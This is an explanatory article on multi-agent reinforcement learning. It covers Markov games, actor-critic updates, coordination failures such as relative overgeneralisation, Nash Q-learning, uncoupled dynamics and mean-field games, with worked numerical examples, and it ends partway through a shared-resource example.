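# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for safety and cooperation: mean-field actor-critic methods and the coordination problems they target

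## Background: agents that learn together, and what cooperation and safety mean for them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), describes applications including warehouse robots, self-driving cars and automated traders.

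An agent learning alone can usually treat the rules of its environment as fixed. This assumption fails when several agents learn together, because each agent's learning changes what the others experience, a problem called non-stationarity. The number of possible joint actions also grows very fast with the number of agents, so mean-field methods let each agent respond to a summary of the group instead of to every other agent. The agents may still settle into behaviour that is bad for them or dangerous, and much of the theory concerns the conditions that rule this out.

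### Markov games, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Written out, it is the list

$$G = \big(N,\; S,\; \{A_i\},\; P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}),\; \{r_i(s, \mathbf{a})\},\; \gamma\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $S$ the set of states, and $A_i$ the set of actions available to agent $i$. When the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ and agent $i$ receives the reward $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. All agents act simultaneously, so none can observe the others' current actions before choosing its own.

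A foraging task from Albrecht and colleagues is a typical Markov game. The state records the position of every agent and item on a grid, each agent moves or tries to collect an item, and an item that two agents collect together is gone from the next state. A Markov game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, the model behind ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with only one state is a single payoff table that the agents play repeatedly.

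A policy gives the probability of each action in each state:

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \Pr(\text{agent } i \text{ takes action } a_i \text{ in state } s).$$

In many applications an agent sees only part of the state, such as the cells near it, and its policy then depends on that observation. The value of a state for agent $i$ is the discounted reward it can expect from there on when all agents follow the joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$:

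$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big].$$

Since this depends on everyone's policy, an agent's value can fall while its own policy stays exactly the same. The Q-function fixes the first joint action and lets the policies take over afterwards:

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s, \mathbf{a}) = r_i(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})\, V_i^{\pi}(s').$$

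### The actor-critic loop

Older methods for learning from rewards include value-based methods, which estimate returns and pick the action with the best estimate, and policy-based methods, which adjust the policy directly. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) explain in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that actor-critic methods do both at once. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value estimate used to evaluate the actor's actions.

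For one agent, a turn of the loop goes like this. In state $s$ the actor draws an action $a$ from its policy. The environment returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The critic had put the value of $s$ at $V(s)$, but the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is a better-informed estimate of the same quantity, because one step of it has actually happened. The gap between the two estimates is the temporal-difference error,

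$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

The critic then moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, $V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$. The actor, whose policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, takes a step of size $\beta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

This makes the action $a$ likelier if $\delta$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The loop then starts again from $s'$.

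Suppose the critic estimates the value of the current state as 2 and the next state as 3, the reward is 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then $\delta = 1 + 2.7 - 2 = 1.7$. The action turned out better than predicted, so the actor makes that action more likely. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the critic's estimate for the current state rises to 2.17. The same logic applies if the critic estimates $Q$ instead of $V$.

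In this loop, each actor learns to increase only its own return. Whether that helps the group depends on the game.

### Two small games

Two payoff tables show the difference. The payoffs come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), and each cell lists the row player's payoff first. In the Stag Hunt, each player chooses between hunting a stag, which requires both players, and foraging alone.

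| Stag Hunt | Hunt | Forage |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Forage** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing only its own part. If $U_i(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies, the condition is

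$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

In the Stag Hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt, since a player who switches to foraging drops from 4 to 3. It is also an equilibrium for both to forage, since a player who switches to hunting drops from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each player hunts with probability one half and expects a payoff of 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (4 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium, and later work extended the result to Markov games, so a lack of equilibria is seldom the problem.

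An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the agents, so we need other terms to compare outcomes. The social optimum is the joint policy with the highest total reward. In the Stag Hunt, this is both agents hunting, with a total of 8, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is both cooperating, with a total of 6. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates mutual defection. It does not Pareto-dominate the outcome in which one player exploits the other, because the exploiter's reward would fall from 4 to 3, but it is better by total reward.

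Exploitability measures how far a joint policy is from being an equilibrium. Write $\Delta_i(\pi)$ for the most that agent $i$ could gain by switching to its best response while the others stay put:

$$\Delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi).$$

In its strictest form, exploitability is the largest of these gains. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for learning in games, instead defines it as the average gain, which is the sum of the gains, called NashConv, divided by the number of players. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the average. All versions are zero at a Nash equilibrium, but away from it they can differ greatly in large populations. For example, if one agent in a thousand could gain 10 and the others nothing, the average is only 0.01.

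Albrecht and colleagues describe a practical test for equilibrium, which estimates the gains from deviating by freezing all policies but one and training that one agent with an ordinary single-agent algorithm. If the training falls short of the true best response, the estimate is too low, so a small measured exploitability can make the policies look closer to equilibrium than they are.

Even a truly small exploitability does not guarantee high payoffs. Albrecht and colleagues construct a two-player game whose only equilibrium gives each player 100. Another outcome gives each player only 1, yet neither could gain more than 1 by deviating from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection has an exploitability of 0 and mutual cooperation has an exploitability of 1, even though cooperation is better for the group.

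### Two different coordination problems

The two tables describe different problems for a group of learners. In the Stag Hunt, the good outcome is an equilibrium, and the agents only have to reach it rather than the worse one. If a player believes that its partner will hunt with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $4q$ from hunting and $3q + (1 - q) = 1 + 2q$ from foraging, so hunting is better only when $q$ exceeds one half. Once both players believe this probability is above one half, self-interest keeps them hunting. The problem of which equilibrium the learners reach is called equilibrium selection.

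Trust does not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who is certain that its partner will cooperate still does better by defecting. Leibo and colleagues attribute defection in the Stag Hunt to fear that the partner will defect, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma to both fear and greed. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, so a method that steers learners towards the better of several equilibria cannot produce cooperation there. The game has to change first, for example in its rewards or in the number of times the players meet.

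The classic way to make cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to repeat the game. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after, steady cooperation earns $3/(1-\gamma)$, while defecting at once earns 4 now and 1 at every later step, or $4 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when $\gamma \geq 1/3$. Folk theorems generalise this result. If agents care enough about the future, equilibria can sustain any achievable returns that give each agent at least what the others could hold it down to. But permanent defection remains an equilibrium, so repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into an equilibrium selection problem like the Stag Hunt. Sustaining cooperation also requires policies with memory, because in a game with one state, a policy that reads only the current state cannot punish defection.

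In a Markov game with many states, no single action counts as cooperating or defecting, so Leibo and colleagues classify whole policies as cooperative or defecting and fill the four cells of the payoff table with the resulting values. In Gathering, one of their test games, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. After 40 million steps of training, agents used the beam more where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the other agent for longer. When peaceful and aggressive policies were matched against one another, their payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

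### Shared, opposed and mixed rewards

The difficulty of cooperation depends on how the agents' rewards are related. In the shared-reward setting, all agents receive the same reward, so an agent cannot improve its own return without improving everyone's. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma receive the sum of their payoffs, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 4 when only one does, and 2 when neither does. Cooperating is then the best choice whatever the partner does.

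Agents with identical interests still face the problem of equilibrium selection. Suppose two players each earn 10 if they choose the same one of two actions and nothing otherwise. They can fail to match, and both choosing at random is itself an equilibrium, worth only 5 on average. Shared rewards also make it hard to tell which agent's actions earned the reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of an agent that walks away from a resource just as its teammate collects another, and so is rewarded for a mistake.

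In the competitive setting, the agents' rewards always add up to the same constant, so one agent can gain only if another loses, and no outcome is better than another for the group as a whole. With only two players, each player's expected reward is the same in every equilibrium, which makes exploitability a far more complete measure of success than in other settings.

All other settings are mixed, including both tables above. In traffic, for example, drivers compete for the road but share an interest in not colliding. Most of the hard questions about cooperation arise in mixed settings, and results from shared-reward or competitive settings do not necessarily apply there.

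### Training together, acting apart

A warehouse robot may have to act on its own sensor readings alone, but the engineers who train it in a simulator can see everything. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses this extra information during training. A critic receives information from all agents, such as their observations and the joint action, while each agent's actor receives only what that agent will have when deployed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this is legitimate because the critics are not used during execution. In the most common version, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, one central critic estimates the joint value and guides a separate actor for each agent.

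A critic that takes the other agents' actions as input can account for their effects instead of treating them as random noise, but it has more to learn. If each of $N$ agents has $k$ actions, there are $k^N$ joint actions, because each agent's actions can occur with every combination of the others'. With 5 actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions, five have 3,125, and ten have 9,765,625. A full table of Q-values needs an entry for every joint action in every state, or $|S|k^N$ entries in total.

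Neural networks can avoid storing the table, but Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, caution that exploring joint actions can still take a great deal of data and computation as $N$ grows, and that centralised training does not always solve the problem. If it matters only how many agents take each action, not which ones, the same ten agents have 1,001 distinguishable combinations. Mean-field models use this reduction, which requires the agents to be interchangeable.

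### Two meanings of safety

Work on safe learning uses the word "safety" for two different things. One is respect for explicit limits. The usual formulation gives the agent a cost $c$ alongside its reward, for instance 1 for every collision, and asks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep the expected cost within a bound $d$:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

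*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the prevailing approach. The approach guarantees a limit only on average, so, leaving discounting aside, a policy that crashes once in every ten runs satisfies a bound of 0.1 collisions per run. Some applications need a limit that holds at every step, such as a cap on a robot's motor torque, where one violation can ruin the hardware. Such a limit is considerably harder to guarantee while the agent is still learning.

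The other meaning is robustness, or reliability when the sensors, the model of the environment or the other agents differ from what training assumed. A common formulation seeks the policy with the best worst case, $\max_\pi \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, u)$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of disturbances $u$ the designer wants to allow for. Kushwaha and colleagues regard this as a separate problem that shares some techniques with constrained learning, although they note that an influential 2015 survey counted worst-case criteria as one kind of safety. A policy can have one property without the other. A delivery robot may stay within its collision limit in the simulator but exceed it once its camera is dirty. Another may deliver on time despite heavy sensor noise but hit people on the way, because neither its reward nor its constraint included collisions.

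Neither kind of safety implies cooperation. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) presents a Stag Hunt in which a player who hunts alone risks being mauled by the stag. A limit on maulings does not favour the better equilibrium, because nobody hunts alone in either one. While the partner's behaviour is uncertain, only foraging is sure to respect the limit. Robustness can work against cooperation. A player who prepares for the worst partner forages, because foraging guarantees 1 and hunting guarantees 0. The same reasoning leads to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so two agents that each guard against the worst get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

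## 1993 to 2003: Why agents that learn at the same time miscoordinate

The simplest way to train several agents is to give each one its own single-agent algorithm, which treats the other agents as part of the environment. Tan (1993) trained simulated hunters this way to chase randomly moving prey on a grid in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents*. In *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad (2019) credit Tan with the first formal version of the method, independent Q-learning, and name non-stationarity as its biggest challenge.

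### Independent Q-learning

Each hunter keeps a table of Q-values for its own actions only. After taking action $a_i$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, it makes the update

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{u} Q_i(s',u) - Q_i(s,a_i)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is a temporal-difference error, computed as if the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value. To keep trying alternatives, the hunters use Boltzmann exploration, which picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i(s,a_i)/T}$. A high temperature $T$ makes the choice nearly random, and a low one favours the action with the highest estimate.

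The learning hunters caught prey much faster than hunters moving at random. When a catch required two hunters, those that could also sense their partner learned slowly at first but eventually performed better than independent hunters ever did. But when hunters with very short sight told each other what they saw, their training got worse.

Independent learning also avoids a table over joint actions. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives an example in which seven independent learners, each with six actions, store a total of 42 values per state instead of 279,936.

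The price is a theoretical guarantee. Watkins and Dayan had proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds an optimal policy in any finite Markov decision process, where transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, spells out when an agent among others faces such a process. If the others' policies $\pi_j$ are fixed, agent $i$ experiences the transition probabilities

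$$P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s),$$

with rewards averaged in the same way, and Q-learning will find its best response. But the formula contains every other agent's policy. Once the others start learning, $P_i$ changes during training and the proof no longer applies. In the Stag Hunt, for example, hunting stops being the better action once the partner hunts less than half the time, although the payoff table stays the same.

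Stored experience also becomes outdated. Many algorithms learn repeatedly from a record of past steps, and Garrido-Merchán points out that those steps come from a joint policy that no longer exists. A centralised critic removes only part of the difficulty, because it accounts for which agent did what, but the joint policy it evaluates keeps changing.

Learning can still converge without the proof. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied agents that share a reward and repeatedly play a game with a single payoff table. They showed that independent Q-learners reach an equilibrium with probability approaching one if step sizes shrink suitably, every agent keeps sampling every action, and exploration gradually fades. However, that equilibrium may not be the one with the highest reward.

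### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier built a small game in which this goes wrong. Both players receive the number in the cell.

| Climbing game | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The players' interests are identical, and the best joint action, (a, a), is an equilibrium. But early in training neither player knows anything, so each faces a partner who picks among the three actions more or less at random. The row player's average rewards are then

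$$\begin{aligned} \text{a:}&\quad (11 - 30 + 0)/3 = -6.33,\\ \text{b:}&\quad (-30 + 7 + 6)/3 = -5.67,\\ \text{c:}&\quad (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67. \end{aligned}$$

For the column player, the averages are −6.33 for a, −7.67 for b and 3.67 for c. Both players estimate that c is the best action and that a has a large negative value, so both move towards c. These estimates are correct for a partner that explores at random, against whom a is worth −6.33 on average, so a longer sample would not change the players' preference for c.

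The move away from a also reinforces itself. Suppose the partner plays a with probability $p$ and splits the rest evenly between b and c. The row player's expected payoff is then $26p - 15$ for a and $2.5 - 2.5p$ for c, so a is better than c only when $p$ exceeds about 0.61. Training starts with $p$ at one third, and $p$ falls as the partner abandons a for the same reason.

This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. An agent rates an action by its average reward over everything the partner might do, so it prefers an action that works acceptably with many of the partner's choices to one that works extremely well with the right choice and terribly with the others.

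The agents do not stay at (c, c), because it is not an equilibrium. Once the column player has settled on c, the row player finds that b earns 6 instead of 5. The column player then finds that b earns 7 instead of 6. At (b, b), neither agent can improve the payoff by switching alone, and whoever tries a first gets −30. Each step takes longer than the last because the agents explore less over time, and Claus and Boutilier warn that this limits the practical use of their convergence guarantee in complicated games. Garrido-Merchán analyses a variant in which (b, c) no longer pays the intermediate 6. The diagonal pays 10, 6 and 4, and the same averaging leads independent learners to the 4, where they stay.

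Claus and Boutilier tested whether agents coordinate better when they can observe each other's actions. Their joint-action learners estimate a value for each pair of actions, but in a simple matching game they coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners. A joint-action learner can have an accurate estimate of 11 for (a, a) and still avoid a, because it weights each pair's value by how often it expects the partner to play the corresponding action. Having these estimates also lets an agent explore by favouring actions whose best possible reward is high. In a related game with penalties for mismatching, two versions of this method reached an optimal equilibrium every time.

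More recent evidence supports this. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compared independent and centralised Q-learning in a small predator-prey world while varying the agents' speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage and often did worse, even when the agents could see the full state.

### Learning to forgive a partner's mistakes

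When a partner's exploration lowers an action's average reward, an agent can try to discount the bad results. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, is the extreme version. An agent raises an estimate when a result exceeds it and ignores all lower results. In the climbing game, the row player's estimates become the best entry in each row, 11, 7 and 5, so it chooses a. An extra rule makes agents keep their current action when several are equally good, which stops them from mixing two different optimal solutions. With this rule, the method provably finds an optimal joint policy in shared-reward games without randomness.

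Randomness breaks it, because an optimist cannot tell a lucky draw from a well-coordinated one. Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise from Matignon and colleagues' own earlier work. It still learns from bad results, but more slowly. If $\delta$ is the bracketed error in the Q-learning update, then

$$Q_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q_i + \alpha\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0,\\ Q_i + \beta\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0, \end{cases} \qquad \alpha > \beta.$$

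If $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$ and the partner explores uniformly, the row player's estimate for a settles where the upward and downward updates cancel, at $11 - Q = 0.1\,(Q + 30) + 0.1\,Q$, or $Q \approx 6.7$. The same calculation gives about 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c. This reverses the order of the three actions, so a looks best even before the partner has learned anything.

However, the estimates are now biased above the average when rewards are random. Suppose (b, b) gave a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 7. With a partner who always plays b, a hysteretic learner would estimate the value of b at about 12.7, above the 11 it could reliably get at (a, a).

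Lenient learning, introduced by Panait and colleagues in 2006, makes the forgiveness temporary. Each action has a temperature that drops every time the agent chooses it. While the temperature is high, the agent ignores most low rewards, assuming that its partner is still exploring. Later it counts them so that its estimate becomes accurate. The temperature schedule must be tuned alongside the exploration schedule, and the two interact. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of their experiments partly because the tuning was so difficult.

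They tested several other methods over 500 trials each, using the best exploration settings they could find. The table gives the share of trials that ended at the optimal joint action.

| Method | Climbing game | Random payoff for (b, b) | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
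| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ tracks how often an action yields its best-known reward and is optimistic about the action in proportion to that frequency. It had the best results, but it works only in games with a single state.

Larger groups make exploration noise worse. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, at least one explores with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At a 10% exploration rate, that is 19% of steps for two agents and 65% for ten.

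All these remedies also assume that the partner caused a bad result by accident. This is reasonable when agents share rewards, but not when their interests differ. In the Stag Hunt, a fully optimistic agent values hunting at 4 and foraging at 3, so it hunts, and it keeps hunting even if its partner never joins in and it earns nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 4, so it defects.

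### Nash Q-learning

Agents with different interests need another approach. In 2003 Hu and Wellman proposed Nash Q-learning, which builds the equilibrium into the update. Each agent estimates everyone's Q-values for every joint action, so it has to observe the others' actions and rewards. When play reaches a new state $s'$, the estimates for that state form a payoff table, the stage game. The agent computes a Nash equilibrium of this table and uses its value where ordinary Q-learning would use a maximum:

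$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\Big[r_i + \gamma\,\mathrm{Nash}_i(s')\Big].$$

Finding equilibria takes extra computation, and replacing the maximum with an equilibrium value can also amplify errors. Single-agent Q-learning converges because errors shrink. If every estimate is within 0.2 of the correct value, the maximum is off by at most 0.2, and discounting reduces that error further. An equilibrium value, however, can change by much more than the estimates do. In the Stag Hunt, suppose the estimated payoff for foraging while the partner hunts rises from 3.9 to 4.1. This removes the equilibrium in which both agents hunt, worth 4, and leaves only one worth 1, so an error of 0.2 in the estimate changes the equilibrium value by 3.

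The convergence theorem therefore needs an assumption that rules out this problem. Garrido-Merchán states it as a condition that either every stage game encountered during learning has a global optimum or every one has a saddle point, and that all agents always select equilibria of that type. A global optimum is a joint action that gives every agent its highest payoff in the table. A saddle point is an equilibrium at which no agent would be worse off if others deviated.

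In the Stag Hunt, mutual hunting is a global optimum and mutual foraging is a saddle point, because a forager earns 3 instead of 1 when its partner switches to hunting. So agents can satisfy the condition and learn either the good outcome or the bad one, depending on a convention that someone has to supply. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also a saddle point.

Many ordinary situations have neither. For example, suppose two vehicles meet at a junction, where the one that goes first gets 2 and the one that waits gets 1, but both get 0 if they both go or both wait. No outcome gives each vehicle its maximum, and in every equilibrium one vehicle can hurt the other by changing its action. A single stage game like this is enough to void the guarantee. A designer can't check for such games beforehand, because stage games consist of estimates that change throughout training. Garrido-Merchán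 concludes that the condition effectively confines the theorem to cooperative and zero-sum games. For two-player zero-sum games, a simpler algorithm, minimax-Q, already converges, because the equilibrium value in those games behaves like a maximum.

In 2005, Zinkevich and colleagues showed that better Q-value estimates would not be enough. They found pairs of Markov games that have identical Q-functions, but each game has only one stationary equilibrium and the two equilibria differ. No rule that derives a stationary policy from Q-values alone can be right in both games.

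### A limit on learning without the others' payoffs

Nash Q-learning relies on agents seeing each other's rewards, which in practice they often cannot. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, examined what is possible without this. They call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and its own payoff function, but not on the payoff functions of others:

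$$\dot{x}_i = F_i(x;\, u_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is player $i$'s strategy, $\dot{x}_i$ is its rate of change and $u_i$ is the player's payoff function. They proved that no uncoupled rule of this form converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. Even within a small family of nearly identical games that each have exactly one equilibrium, every such rule fails in at least one game, so the failure does not come from having to choose between several equilibria.

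One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, each with two actions and each wanting to differ from the next player. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks each action half the time. If player 3's payoff for one of its two ways of differing from player 1 rises by about 4%, player 1 must play one action 51% of the time to keep player 3 indifferent, even though player 1's own payoffs haven't changed. A rule that converges to equilibrium must stop adjusting player 1's strategy at this new point. But player 1's rule doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so it also stops at 51% in the original game, where it should return to 50%.

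The same argument applies to each player, so none of them corrects its own deviations. The matrix describing motion near the equilibrium therefore has zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues add up to zero. The stable convergence that the theorem considers requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

The theorem does not assume that players are rational or even try to improve their payoffs. It covers only smooth, deterministic, continuous-time rules that respond to current strategies and have no memory of past play. No such uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge in every game, but Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in special families, such as two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. In a potential game, a single function tracks what any player gains by switching strategies, and shared-reward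 games are the simplest case. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in general games, where players condition their actions on a common signal, as drivers do with a traffic light.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), showed that if a game has a pure equilibrium, meaning one without randomised strategies, players can reach such an equilibrium with probability one by experimenting at random and remembering the last two periods. Under one such rule, each player repeats its action if the last two periods were identical and the action was a best reply, and otherwise chooses at random.

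This is closer to a blind search through the joint actions than to learning, and the players stop at whichever equilibrium they reach first, good or bad. One period of memory is not enough for such a guarantee. Garrido-Merchán adds that no uncoupled rule with finite memory makes the players' action probabilities converge to Nash equilibrium in every game.

### Which equilibrium survives continued exploration

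Random experimentation also affects which equilibrium agents reach. Garrido-Merchán calculates this effect exactly for a Stag Hunt. Two players who hunt the stag together get 4 each. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 1. Hunting the stag therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the partner does so with probability above two thirds.

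The players follow log-linear learning, in which one player at a time revises its action using Boltzmann exploration on its actual payoffs. Here $\beta = 1/T$, so a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

| $\beta$ | Time with both on stag (4 each) | Time with both on hare (3 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

As mistakes become rarer, the players spend nearly all their time at the worse equilibrium, where both hunt hare. A player who leaves the stag by mistake loses 1 unit of payoff, compared with 2 for leaving the hare, and once one player leaves the stag, its partner's best reply is to switch to hare as well. Boltzmann exploration makes mistakes that lose more payoff exponentially rarer, so the players leave the stag equilibrium far more often than the hare equilibrium, and the ratio of time at hare to time at stag is $e^{\beta}$.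 Game theorists call the equilibrium that better withstands a partner's mistakes risk-dominant.

Exploration does not always favour the worse outcome. In the Stag Hunt of Leibo and colleagues, where two players who both forage earn only 1 each, a player who deviates by mistake loses 1 at either equilibrium, and the players spend equal time at each. In another game, two players earn 3 each for matching on one action, 1 each for matching on the other and nothing for a mismatch. The better equilibrium is then also the more robust one, and log-linear learning selects it. The risk arises in games where cooperation has a higher payoff but a partner's lapse causes a large loss.

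The calculation is exact for this learning rule and this two-player game. Garrido-Merchán concludes more broadly that independent learners who keep exploring settle on the equilibrium most robust to a partner's mistakes, and that more samples, a larger network or a better learning rate will not close the gap. The percentages in the table already assume unlimited experience. Getting from 3 to 4 requires changing how the agents compare the two actions, such as through the optimism of hysteretic and lenient learners or through later methods that steer learners towards the cooperative equilibrium.

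## From 2006: Replacing a crowd by its distribution, and the gap between selfish and cooperative solutions

The methods of the last section get harder to use as agents are added. In the mid-2000s, Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, worked out how a very large crowd can be easier to analyse than a small one. Among thousands of similar agents, no single one noticeably affects the rest, so each can respond to the population's distribution (the share of agents in each state) and ignore which agent is in which state. Lasry and Lions called such a model a mean-field game, after a method in statistical physics that replaces the separate pulls of many particles with their average pull.

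### What the agents must have in common

In *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, Laurière (2025) names two assumptions behind this replacement. Homogeneity means all agents face the same transition rules and reward function, though their states can differ. Anonymity means an agent's rewards and transitions depend on the others only through their distribution, so nothing changes for it if two other agents swap places. Under both assumptions, a designer can look for an equilibrium in which everyone follows the same policy, and study one representative agent instead of the whole population.

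Replacing a crowd by its distribution keeps the description the same size as the group grows. A distribution over five actions is always five shares that add up to one, while the number of distinguishable joint actions keeps rising even if the agents are interchangeable.

Many real groups violate one of the assumptions. A driver who wants to follow one particular car violates anonymity, and a central bank among small lenders has too much influence to be averaged in with the rest. For such cases, Laurière describes extensions that divide the population into several uniform groups, weight the interactions by a network, or add one major player to the crowd.

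### One formula, two problems

Write $J(\pi;\mu)$ for the expected return of one agent that follows policy $\pi$ while the population's distribution moves along a path $\mu = (\mu_t)$. Write $\mu^{\pi}$ for the path that results when everyone follows $\pi$. A mean-field equilibrium is a pair $(\pi^*, \mu^*)$ that meets two conditions:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{best response:}&\quad J(\pi^*;\mu^*) \ge J(\pi;\mu^*) \ \text{ for every policy } \pi,\\ \text{consistency:}&\quad \mu^* = \mu^{\pi^*}. \end{aligned}$$

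The agent takes the crowd's path as given and finds its best policy, which must produce the same path when everyone adopts it. This is a fixed-point problem. Once the path is fixed, a single agent faces an ordinary decision problem whose rules may vary over time but do not depend on what it does. The non-stationarity described in the last section remains as the difficulty of finding a path that the agents' responses reproduce.

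Mean-field control uses the same function $J$ but asks for the policy that is best when everyone follows it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi;\mu^{\pi}).$$

No separate consistency condition is needed here, because the distribution changes with the policy during the optimisation. One can think of a planner who prescribes a policy to the whole population, or of agents who have agreed to act jointly. The solution is the social optimum among policies that all agents share.

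Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, set the two problems side by side in continuous time, with costs to minimise in place of rewards. An agent pays a cost $f_0(x,\mu)$ that depends on its own state and on the distribution, plus a cost for moving. Each problem leads to a pair of equations, one that runs forward in time for the agent's state and one that runs backward for how much a small change in that state matters. The running terms of the two backward equations differ by a single expression,

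$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\big[\partial_\mu f_0(\tilde X_t, \mu_t)(X_t)\big],$$

which appears only in the control problem. It averages, over all the other agents $\tilde X_t$, how much their costs change when this agent's state shifts slightly. Economists would call it an externality. A selfish agent leaves the term out because others bear that cost.

Under suitable conditions, a mean-field equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game with finitely many agents, and the error shrinks as the population grows.

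### An example worked through

Suppose that many agents harvest a shared resource. Each chooses an effort $a$ and earns

$$a(1-m) - \frac{a^2}{2},$$

where $m$ is the average effort. Harvesting pays less per unit of effort when others harvest more, and effort is increasingly tiring.

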